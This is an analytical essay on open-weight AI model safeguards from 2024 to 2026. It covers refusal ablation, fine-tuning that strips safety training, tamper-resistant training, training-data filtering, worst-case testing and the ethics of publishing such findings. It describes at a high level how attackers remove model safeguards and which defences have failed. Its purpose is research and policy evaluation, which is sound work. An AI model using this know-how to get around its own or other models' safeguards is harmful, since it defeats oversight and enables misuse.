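The general gap at release has not changed much in more than two years. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, only a week more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Compared with the closed models of their day, the two releases would have looked about equally risky, although the later model can do far more.

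### Moving baselines

A marginal-risk assessment that always uses the latest models as its baseline cannot detect risk that accumulates over successive releases. Suppose that developers may release an open model if it raises the risk by no more than 25% over the best open model already available, and that each new model raises it by 20%. Every release would pass, but the risk would slightly more than double after four releases and be about six times as high after ten.

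The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains this objection, and Tse and colleagues repeat it in their November 2026 framework. Methods of removing refusals can accumulate in the same way. The inventor of each new method can say it only makes an existing result easier to get, but in the earlier hypothetical example, the two steps from fine-tuning to automated ablation together cut the work by a factor of 90.

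The framework that Kapoor and colleagues published two years before the 2026 report suggests an answer to it. Their definition of marginal risk includes older technology, such as web search, among its baselines. What people could do before language models existed does not change, so an assessor who keeps it among the baselines can see the total increase in risk.

A fixed baseline, though, measures how much risk has built up, which matters to a government, but not how much difference a developer would make by holding back a particular model. The other half of the definition, the comparison with closed models, does not solve the problem either, because closed models improve about as fast as open ones and that baseline moves too. This comparison also tends to overstate what attackers can already do, because the providers of closed models can step in when they see misuse.

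Kapoor and colleagues also expected the risk to change as society's defences improve. If defenders fully adapt to each small increase in risk before the next one arrives, the increases do not add up. This is a good reply where defences keep pace, but AISI's estimates suggest that defenders against hacking have only a few months to adapt to each increase.

Lambert, who has long defended open models, adds evidence to the definition from Kapoor and colleagues. In early October 2026 he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos, the closed model Anthropic had announced in April with warnings about its hacking ability. More than a month after Z.AI released the weights, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He concluded that an open release of Mythos itself would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

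He returned to the question on 30 October, after a wave of critical software flaws came to light. He largely stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what would have followed. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry works with software.

Lambert's evidence counts against the prediction that one sufficiently capable open model would cause a sudden disaster. It is much weaker evidence against the moving-baselines objection, which concerns a series of accelerations that each look tolerable. A month or two is also a short time to judge, because victims may not discover an attack for a while and can seldom tell which model the attacker used.

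### Reassessment after release

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tool use or release method. They also recommend that developers periodically review whether the general growth in models' abilities has changed the level of risk at which a release is acceptable. This periodic review addresses moving baselines because it covers the accumulated trend rather than a single model.

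The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model can move into the red zone after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. Tse and colleagues say the response must then shift to the wider ecosystem, including hosting sites and the companies that build on the model. Developers have to rely on indirect signs of problems, such as modified versions on public sites, shared incident reports, and patterns of abuse on similar closed models.

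These recommendations set no interval for the periodic review, and they call for new tests only when developers change their own models. If someone else published a cheaper way of removing refusals, no one would have to test again. Tse and colleagues also scale the effort to a model's distance from the best closed models, with only light measures for models well below them. This reintroduces the moving baseline, because an open model of a given ability needs less and less scrutiny as closed models improve, even if it could do just as much damage as before.

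The framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so the company is describing its own conduct. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then offered it more widely through an API, and published the weights last. The delay gave defenders some time, but people were sharing versions with refusals removed within weeks of the weights' release.

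### The base-model premise since 2024

Arditi and colleagues had dropped the premise about public base models by October 2024. It would be harder to defend now because developers do not always publish a base model. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b without its base model.

Even a public base model is a poorer substitute than it used to be. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.AI said in its announcement that "every gain comes from post-training", the training applied to the base model (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The base model therefore lacks whatever makes GLM-5.3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2. noze describes the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Flash, another Chinese model.

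Someone who wants those abilities without the refusals has to start from the finished model and remove its refusals. In 2024 one could say that a chat model with its refusals removed offered little more than the base model plus some convenience. With a model like GLM-5.3, the modified model also has abilities that the base model lacks.

The marginal-risk argument therefore depends almost entirely on fine-tuning, and that premise may also be weaker for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates misuse among well-resourced groups. Fine-tuning generally needs more memory than running a model, so the work that refusal ablation saves may have grown as models got larger. If so, the number of extra uses has changed too, though the table holds it fixed. However, people who pay a company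 to host a version with refusals removed don't need to make one themselves.

### Defenders, researchers and the decision to release weights

The product so far includes only harm, but Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders may gain more from capable models than attackers do. Defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. A skilled and well-funded team could already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less to what it can do. He also notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work.

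Saxe accepts that attackers can remove a model's safety training and then train it further for hacking, which could make it more useful to them than a closed model. He still wants American companies to release open weights more aggressively, because he thinks it would be very risky for them to abandon that market.

His case is strongest for organisations that can test and update their own software quickly. Lee's experiment shows a difficulty for everyone else. When Firefox's developers publish a fix, they also reveal the flaw, and a model can exploit it before users receive the update. Defenders with excellent tools would still face that delay. And if most of the gain goes to attackers who could not have broken in before, the best teams' abilities are the wrong baseline.

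Some research can be done with open models but not with closed ones. AISI warns about the risks of open models, but one of its teams does safety research that requires access to weights. Kapoor and colleagues describe a 2022 study that simulated how people behave online, including the abuse they write. The researchers deliberately used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the abuse. Defenders investigating an attack can also run an open model on their own computers, without sending sensitive data to another company. Models with their refusals removed can be used for the same purposes when an ordinary model would refuse.

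Releasing a model's weights also affects far more uses than publishing a method for removing its refusals. Suppose that people use stripped versions of one model 50,000 times a year, and that 10,000 of those uses happen only because an easier method exists. If the developer had kept the weights private, none of the 50,000 would have happened, and neither would any misuse of the unmodified model, which matters when the model rarely refuses anyway. But a method applies to every later open model on which it works, while each release concerns only one model, so the difference is smaller over several years.

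Keeping one model private would achieve less than this example suggests, because users could turn to another. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese and American open-weight models were about three months apart in December 2026. If every Chinese developer had stopped releasing weights, the best open model would have been at most about three months further behind. A developer can therefore defend a release as Arditi and colleagues defended their method, by pointing out that something nearly as good is already available.

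## What developers can claim about open-weight safeguards since 2024

If a developer reports that an open-weight model refuses 98% of harmful requests, that figure applies only to the model as released. Anyone can change the weights, and nobody can infer a changed copy's refusal rate from the original figure. Fine-tuning had already made Llama 2's refusal rate collapse in 2023, and Arditi and colleagues then showed that a similar collapse required no training.

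Most people run a model as they find it. A high refusal rate for the original model is therefore still evidence about accidental harm and about users who give up after a refusal, but not about people who alter models or download altered copies.

The 13 models had ordinary safety fine-tuning, which nobody had designed to survive changes to the weights, so the finding did not show that every possible safeguard is equally fragile. In their April 2024 post, Arditi and colleagues wrote that they were not certain the single refusal direction would turn up in larger models or in models fine-tuned by other methods. Since then, some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, some have tried to make the whole model resist further training, and others have left dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less dangerous knowledge to protect.

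### Refusals that do not depend on one direction

Neel Nanda named a Meta paper on guarding against the technique as one of his favourites among the papers that followed the refusal study. He most likely meant *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), by Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta.

Yu and colleagues mainly studied jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. They applied four known jailbreaking methods to 400 malicious requests and examined the successful prompts' effects inside three open models. All four methods weakened the refusal direction, so the models processed harmful requests more like harmless ones. When the researchers restored the direction to its usual strength, the attacks largely stopped working and the quality of the replies did not fall.

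Yu and colleagues' defence is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to behave well anyway. This usually takes a lot of computing, because finding a single working attack can take thousands of runs of the model. Yu and colleagues avoided that search by suppressing the refusal direction themselves during training. They taught the model to refuse harmful requests regardless, so it had to learn to recognise harm by other signs. They report that this made three models significantly more robust to a range of attacks and preserved their general abilities, while using much less computing than earlier adversarial training.

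Arditi and colleagues had hoped for this kind of benefit, since the defence is built directly on their finding. The defence also helps closed models, which face the same prompts. The gain is less certain for an open-weight model. Yu and colleagues argue that removing a single direction is less likely to damage the safeguards of a model trained this way, but someone who has the weights can try other changes, including fine-tuning. A developer could reasonably claim that the model better resists jailbreak prompts, and perhaps the simplest form of refusal ablation, but not that its refusals will survive a determined attempt to remove them.

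### One direction or several

Describing refusal as a single direction now looks too simple. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some concerned safety, such as refusing to help with a crime. In others, the model declined because it lacked the ability, the question was missing information, or it had mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one.

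Each kind of refusal had its own direction. Joad and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Google's Gemma 2, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, at much the same rate for each direction. The manner of refusal varied, and the model might cite a policy, ask for missing details or change the subject. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that many kinds of refusal share, along with more specialised features that determine the style.

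When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, as they had in 2024. Refusals in four other categories persisted at rates of roughly 30% to 50%, but nobody relies on those to prevent misuse. They cover cases such as a user asking the model about its body or leaving out half of the question.

The newer work corrects the explanation but doesn't change the practical conclusion. The conclusion might have changed if the safety refusals had depended on several independent directions, because removing one would then have left the others in place. But the three models are small and fairly old, and the largest models of 2026 may store refusals differently. Most of the evidence about those larger models comes from people who remove their refusals.

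### Training a model to resist further training

A more ambitious approach is tamper resistance, where the developer tries to make a safeguard survive changes to the weights. The best-known attempt is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published in August 2024. They repeatedly simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model so that the safeguard would survive each one. Tse and colleagues say this line of research aims to make removing a safeguard cost about as much as retraining the model.

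Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples. These safeguards were a large improvement on ordinary safety fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues had substantially weakened in 2023 with ten examples.

In December 2024, Qi and several co-authors re-examined this defence and a related one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test, even different random choices in a training run, could make a safeguard that had looked durable fail. They concluded that such defences are very hard even to test, that the results can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is, and that researchers should limit their claims to attacks they have defined precisely and tested thoroughly.

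A safeguard that usually works can still fail because an attacker can try again. If it survives 19 out of 20 attacks, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of breaking it at least once. One success is enough to produce a copy that others can download. An average over a few test runs does not show this risk, so a developer should report the worst run and the number of runs.

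The defences have mostly failed later tests. The 2026 review by Casper and colleagues found that the best of them withstood only several hundred steps of attack by other teams. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models by deception, reports that another 2026 study independently broke the defence of Tamirisa and colleagues.

Similar methods that try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, known as unlearning, have done worse. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have broken leading methods with as few as ten examples unrelated to the targeted subject, which suggests that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

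Several hundred steps is a modest obstacle to anyone who can fine-tune. It could matter more to people who can't if a defence also stopped refusal ablation, because they would again depend on someone with more skill. Researchers have begun to work on such defences, and *Fool's Gold* mentions "abliteration-resistant tuning".

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals exposes capabilities it already has. Developers who filter the training data try to limit those capabilities. Refusal ablation doesn't work against this kind of safeguard because it can't supply the missing knowledge.

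For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

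An attacker can still teach such a model, but has to find the material and pay for the training, which takes a good deal more than undoing a refusal. This is the strongest result so far for any open-weight safeguard, though it has several limits.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A model with web access is therefore less well protected than tests without web access would suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers also can't be sure that they have caught every relevant document in a very large dataset, or that they know which documents produce which abilities.

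Hacking is a difficult case because attacking software takes skills close to those needed to write and repair it. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

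Moonshot's model did lose some ability that customers might have paid for. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points higher without the removal, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. Much of that remaining improvement probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the product.

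The two scores also don't measure how durable the reduction is or how many real attacks it would prevent. O'Brien and colleagues showed durability by trying hard to restore what they had left out, which a before-and-after comparison doesn't do. People might restore the missing hacking skills with fairly little effort, since a model that is already a strong programmer has less to learn than one that knows no virology. Moonshot can say that it made the model somewhat worse at hacking, but it would need other evidence to say that it had made the model safe to release or that an attacker could not restore the lost skills.

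| Safeguard | What it protects against | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that don't depend on one direction (Yu and colleagues) | Jailbreak prompts; possibly simple refusal ablation | More robust to several attacks in three models; no claim to stop fine-tuning |
| Tamper-resistant training (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Fine-tuning that would remove the safeguard | Hundreds of steps in the original tests; other teams have since broken it |
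| Filtered training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | Any method that only removes refusals, and much fine-tuning | Up to 10,000 steps in small models; fails if the user supplies the information |
| Filtered training data (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Use of the model for hacking | Score down from 90.5% to 81%; durability unknown |

### Testing the worst case

A developer can also assume that every safeguard will fail and estimate how much damage the model could then do. OpenAI did this before releasing its open models in August 2025. Its researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b for dangerous biological work and another for hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They let the biology version browse the web, so the test also covered an attacker who looks up information the model lacks.

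Both versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI concluded that a determined attacker could not raise the open model to that level.

This kind of claim is more robust than a refusal rate because it doesn't depend on the model's refusals. If the tests were good, publishing an easier way to remove refusals would not change the conclusion. OpenAI's failure to produce a dangerous version is informative because it had more expertise and computing power than nearly any attacker. The same failure by a company with two engineers would be much weaker evidence.

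The claim covers only biology and hacking, however, not fraud or sexual images. It can also go out of date as people find better ways to train the model and connect it to better tools after its release. Even a thorough test shows only what the testers' own attacks could get out of the model, so the true worst case may be worse.

Few developers had published anything similar by July 2025. That month, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) noted that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1, and that public information did not suggest that leading open-weight developers tested their models rigorously. Dombrowski and colleagues released software to measure the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them. They cite Arditi and colleagues and list refusal ablation as one way to remove safeguards.

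Developers can use refusal ablation themselves to learn in an afternoon roughly how their model would behave without its refusals, but this is only a minimum test. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to cover every kind of change someone could make to the weights, including fine-tuning, direct edits, compression and merging with other models. They would allow an unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and its modified versions.

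That standard is demanding for a very capable model, but it is the right one because the developer knows that versions with the refusals removed will appear, usually within weeks.

### Turning "this model is safe" into a testable claim

No test can disprove the claim "this model is safe", because it doesn't specify who might misuse the model or what would count as harm. A developer can make the claim testable by stating the attacker's access, budget and skill, and the harm to be measured.

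Suppose that a developer is worried about help with dangerous biology. The best open-weight model already available scores 52% on a private test of hazardous laboratory questions once its refusals are gone. The developer decides in advance that anything above 62% would be an unacceptable increase, and makes this claim:

> Someone with the full weights, a search tool, $1,000, two weeks and fine-tuning experience, but no biology training, cannot produce a version that scores above 62% on this test.

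This attacker resembles the second of Tse and colleagues' four tiers, a skilled developer with a single machine. The model's developer hires people to act as this attacker, and also pays a professional team to find out what an attacker could do with a larger budget.

| Version of the model | Cost to the attacker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Nothing | 3%, because it refuses nearly every question |
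| Refusals removed by ablation | $5 | 55% |
| Best of 20 fine-tuned versions | $1,000 | 58% |
| Best version from a professional team | $50,000 | 71% |

A developer would be tempted to publish the 3% figure, but it applies only to people who use the model without modifying it. The claim passes at $1,000 and would fail at $50,000. Both results are useful, and a reader told only that the model is "safe" would learn neither.

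The passing result is also uncertain if the test has only 200 questions. A score of 58% would then have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true figure could be as high as 65%, which is above the limit. With 600 questions, the margin shrinks to about four points, just small enough to keep the whole range within the limit.

The $1,000 limit in the last row describes what one attacker can do alone, so the claim protects the public only if nobody shares the 71% version. That is a poor assumption for any popular model, given the record of stripped models since 2024. For a harm as serious as a biological weapon, the developer should probably set the budget at the level of the most capable group likely to share its version.

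How the testers score answers also matters. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a sensible method. It gave 100 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, to each of 20 systems, including versions before and after refusal ablation. It used several automated judges to identify refusals and checked them against a sample labelled by people. In the invented example, the testers would also have to grade whether the answers were correct, since a model stripped of its refusals has not become dangerous if its answers are confident nonsense.

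Even correct answers are only a proxy for harm, since a high score on written questions may not help a novice in a laboratory. Finding out would require a trial with real people. A developer can also easily game a claim this narrow by choosing an attack budget that the model happens to withstand. Outsiders can at least see the budget and object to it, which they can't do when a developer reports only a refusal rate measured without an attacker.

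### Whether the finding informed release decisions

Arditi and colleagues hoped their result would lead to better-informed decisions about releasing powerful models. The first chance came in the spring of 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that set safety requirements for developers of highly capable models. The version then in circulation would have required a developer that found hazardous capabilities in a model to maintain safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harm, which is hard to promise for an open-weight model.

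The refusal post reached that debate within five days. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz linked to it in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, published on 2 May 2024, which answered objections to the bill. But opponents of the bill were using the same weakness to argue against it. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that safety belongs to applications and not to models, just as nobody can judge a blender by its motor. It pointed out that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training, so on this view the law would have demanded something impossible.

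Both sides could accept that refusals in open models were fragile and still disagree about who should bear the consequences, so another demonstration of the fragility could not settle the dispute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The US government's NTIA published its report on open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA wrote that malicious people can remove safeguards by fine-tuning and then freely distribute the model, which limits the value of the safeguards. Its notes cite *BadLlama*, one of the 2023 fine-tuning studies. NTIA may have relied on the older research partly because of timing. It based its findings largely on consultation, including 332 comments on a request it had published in February, two months before the refusal post.

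NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to permanently rule out restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In its chapter on public safety, it acknowledged that understanding of how well different safeguards work relative to one another was limited. Refusal ablation added a little to that understanding, but NTIA already knew that refusals could be removed. It lacked evidence about harm and about safeguards that might last.

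The international reports reach similar conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update has a passage on open weights that discusses people who disable safeguards by fine-tuning, but doesn't mention refusal ablation. It calls the available protections immature. The 2023 studies and the later failures of unlearning would support these conclusions even if Arditi and colleagues had never published.

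The refusal paper has a clearer, though indirect, link to the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its discussion of worst-case testing for open-weight models, the Consensus cites Dombrowski and colleagues, who cite the refusal paper. It recommends that developers test models before release, mainly against malicious fine-tuning, and treats filtered training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

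OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to remove its refusals. It became common for people who write about the risks of open models to hold that a developer should not count on refusals once the weights are public. Fine-tuning research had already shown this, and refusal ablation seems to have made it more vivid.

It is hard to find a release that anyone stopped or delayed because of the finding. Nanda wrote in 2026 that the paper had probably made people more aware of how fragile these safeguards are, but he didn't know whether that had changed anything. He guessed that it had affected research more than policy or misuse. The public record contains little evidence against his guess about policy. Developers kept releasing stronger open models, and the most careful of them shifted their effort from refusals to the training data and to testing what a model could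 do once its refusals were removed.

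## Publishing interpretability findings that double as attacks, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Arditi and colleagues published an explanation of refusal, a method for removing it and a demonstration that readers could run, all together. They could have released these separately. Shevlane and Dafoe describe disclosure as a range from full publication to none, in which researchers choose what to release, to whom and when. Each alternative would have had drawbacks and prevented some harm, though in this case both were often small.

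### Other ways to publish

Not publishing at all would have prevented the most misuse, but probably for less than a year, because other groups were close to an equivalent method. During that time, fewer hobbyists would have removed refusals from models that could do fairly little damage. Other researchers would also have gone without the finding and whatever they built on it. For example, a mostly Meta team trained models to refuse without relying on the refusal direction, and it could not have started until someone described that direction.

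The team could have published the paper without the demonstration code. Other researchers would have needed longer to check the result, and people who can run a script but not write one would have had to wait for someone else to write it. That would probably have taken only weeks, since one skilled hobbyist could write a script from the paper and share it.

Arditi and colleagues' new evidence came from removing the direction. They also found that strengthening it makes a model refuse harmless requests, but they called that result unsurprising and said that earlier work had implied it. A more cautious paper might have reported only the second finding, which helps nobody misuse a model, but any specialist who read it could have guessed that removing the direction was worth trying.

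Delay alone would have done little. If the team had waited six months, hobbyists would have started six months later, but so would research on defences, and developers would have been no better prepared. A delay helps more if someone uses the time to build a defence or change the next model.

Sharing the method only with vetted researchers would have kept it from most hobbyists until someone leaked or rediscovered it. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from March 2023, as evidence that developers struggle to restrict access to a model's weights. A method that can be described in a few sentences would be even harder to contain. Someone would also have had to decide who qualified, and independent researchers would probably have had the most trouble qualifying.

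Vetting recipients works better for model files than for ideas. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of models that write code, publishes its measurements and testing software but restricts its altered models to people with an institutional affiliation and a stated research purpose. This restriction does little harm to other researchers, but it also prevents little misuse, because anyone can remove refusals from the same models with public tools.

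The remaining option was to publish the attack together with a defence, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) does. It shows that the refusal direction also exists in models that don't use the standard transformer design. Its defence strengthens that direction whenever a detector flags a prompt as harmful. In one model, this cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak prompt from 98% to 5%. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the detector, so the defence protects against jailbreak prompts but not against the attack that the paper makes easier.

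Arditi and colleagues had no defence to publish in April 2024. Developing one would have taken months and a lot of computing, and it could have protected only later models. A team mostly from Meta produced a partial defence before the end of the year because it could read about their finding.

The team's easiest precaution would have been to tell developers, wait a few weeks and then publish the paper without the demonstration. This would have prevented very little, since neither the delay nor the omission would have stopped people from writing and sharing their own scripts.

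### Telling developers first

Coordinated disclosure, or telling a system's maker about a flaw before telling the public, works for ordinary software because the maker can send users a fix.

Suppose a researcher tells a developer about refusal ablation in January, the developer trains a more resistant model by June, and the researcher then publishes. The delay protects only the June model. Everyone who wants the January model still has it or can get a copy, and the published method works on it as well as it would have in January.

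A software flaw also usually affects one product. Refusal ablation worked on all 13 models tested, so it exposed a weakness in how developers in general taught models to refuse. A researcher would have had to warn all of them, including companies that had not yet released a model, and a warning sent to more people is less likely to stay secret.

Notifying developers can still affect models they have not released. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can remove refusals from a copy to see what it would do, change the model's training, or decide to withhold the weights. For open models, the most useful developers to warn are therefore those about to release one, who may not have made the models in the paper. For example, a warning could have reached Meta before it released Llama 3, though it probably would not have stopped the release.

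Two AI companies faced a similar choice in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

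These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so, like the fragility of refusals, they can't be fixed with a small correction. But cryptographers already have a replacement in post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, and the US government has urged others to hurry. Secrecy therefore gives people time to switch, whereas model developers had nothing comparable to adopt in April 2024.

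The comparison is closer for old data, because a new encryption standard does not protect messages someone has already recorded, just as a better model does not change the copies people have downloaded. But the new standard protects everything sent afterwards, including messages from would-be attackers, whereas nobody can make users of open models switch to a version that refuses.

Anthropic had treated earlier findings differently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. By that test alone, refusal ablation would have called for restraint, because people were using the 13 models. But the case for secrecy is weaker when much is already public, and by April 2024 anyone could read that fine-tuning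 removed refusals.

The day before the joint statement, which cites her, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess and respond to them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same ones. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but openly attacking and repairing systems has been normal practice in her field for decades.

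Her distinction supports studying how refusals fail, including by breaking them, but it does not settle how much of the result to publish. Her confidence in open scrutiny also comes from a field where designers replace what others break. Researchers have broken refusals repeatedly since 2023, and developers have had much less success replacing them.

### The same decision judged in 2024 and in 2026

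An assessor can judge the April 2024 publication by what people knew at the time, and again by the evidence up to December 2026. The first table uses Shevlane and Dafoe's factors.

| Factor | Known in April 2024 | Known in December 2026 | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' other sources | Fine-tuning and shared stripped models | The same for experts, but hundreds of people began only once a tool did the work | Partly |
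| Sharing among attackers | Hobbyists post stripped models | They also share scripts, and companies sell access | Partly |
| Ability to use the finding | Takes programming skill and a machine that can run the model | Takes one command | Yes |
| What defenders already knew | That refusals were fragile, but not why | The same | No |
| More work on defences | The team hoped for it | Several groups have built on the finding | Yes |
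| An effective fix | None | Partial fixes for new models, some of them unreliable | Slightly |
| Spreading a fix | Impossible for downloaded copies | Still impossible | No |
| Size of the possible harm | Fairly low | Higher, most clearly in hacking | Yes |

Attackers gained more than the team expected, because the method became much easier to use and the models became more capable. Defenders also gained, because researchers did the work the team had hoped for. But the defences are still weak. *INSEP* (2026), a defence paper from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, reports that several published defences give little or no protection on some models, and that two of them reduce harm by damaging the model.

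The second table follows the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues, with the method in place of a model.

| Step | Known in April 2024 | Known in December 2026 | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | People who want answers that a model refuses to give | Also sellers of uncensored services | Partly |
| 2. Existing risk | Fine-tuning for under $200; cruder stripped models already public | The same, because later events don't alter what existed then | No |
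| 3. Existing defences | Law, spam filters and hosting rules | The same, with hosting rules weaker than they looked | Slightly |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | None in either direction | Real demand, but no measured harm that anyone has traced to the method | Partly |
| 5. Ease of defending | Unknown | Hard inside the model; outside it, defenders against hacking have months to prepare | Yes |
| 6. Assumptions | Anyone who cared would fine-tune; models can't do much damage | The first was wrong, and the second is becoming less true | Yes |

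The fourth and sixth steps matter most. In April 2024 an assessor could have called the marginal risk small only by assuming that there was little unmet demand, which turned out to be wrong. But the new evidence is about how many people make stripped models. It doesn't show how many victims there are or how many would have escaped harm without the method, so anyone who requires proof of added harm before calling a publication a mistake still doesn't have it.

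The two frameworks also lead to different conclusions about the later growth. A marginal-risk comparison allows the assessor to consider how likely another group was to publish the method. On that basis, the 2024 paper is responsible for roughly the first year of easier removal. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's field-wide approach, the thousands of ablated models are evidence against the general practice of publishing such methods, regardless of which team published first.

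It would be unfair to blame the team for failing to predict a one-command tool that appeared 19 months later. But they could have examined the assumption about demand in April 2024, when people were already downloading models with their refusals removed. The team could have asked some of those users whether they had tried fine-tuning and why they had given up, or timed a few hobbyists on both methods. Either would have taken days and been better evidence about the added risk than the fact that experts could fine-tune.

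Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that researchers should consider the whole population of possible wrongdoers, not just the most capable. The argument that anyone who really cared would fine-tune considers only the most capable and determined. It works well for governments and organised criminals, who gain little from a shortcut, but poorly for everybody else.

### "Already possible" in later papers

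Some papers from 2025 and 2026 still defend their publication by saying that people could already do what the papers describe. *Centered Ablation* (2026) says that methods for removing refusals from open-weight models are already public and that its own technique is not a stronger attack. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) points to blog posts, preprints and open-source code that document the techniques it compares. *Willing but Unable* adds that anyone able to apply the method to a code-writing model does not need the paper. These examples are too few and too unevenly chosen to show how common the argument is.

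The baseline for marginal risk has since moved. Arditi and colleagues cited the fine-tuning studies of 2023, and *Centered Ablation* cites Arditi and colleagues. Each claim of little added risk may be accurate, but earlier documentation only shows that a capable reader could find the technique. It doesn't account for people who would use an easier version but had not used the old one.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) releases models whose refusals have been removed. The study checked nine of the original models and found that other people had already published versions of all nine without refusals. For five of them, it also tested how well the public versions worked. For the other four, it only confirmed that such versions existed, so it claims that comparable models are available, not that they are equally effective. This careful claim covers only what was already available, and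 a better or more convenient version could still attract new users.

The same study withholds its stripped versions of one model, Google's Gemma 2, even though others are public. Google's licence forbids attempts to get around safety filters, and the study could not establish that it had permission to redistribute the altered files. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* likewise withholds altered weights where the original model lacks a clearly permissive licence. Going by the licence is practical because anyone can look it up, but it is a poor guide to danger, since the most capable open models may have the most permissive terms, as GLM-5.3-Flash does.

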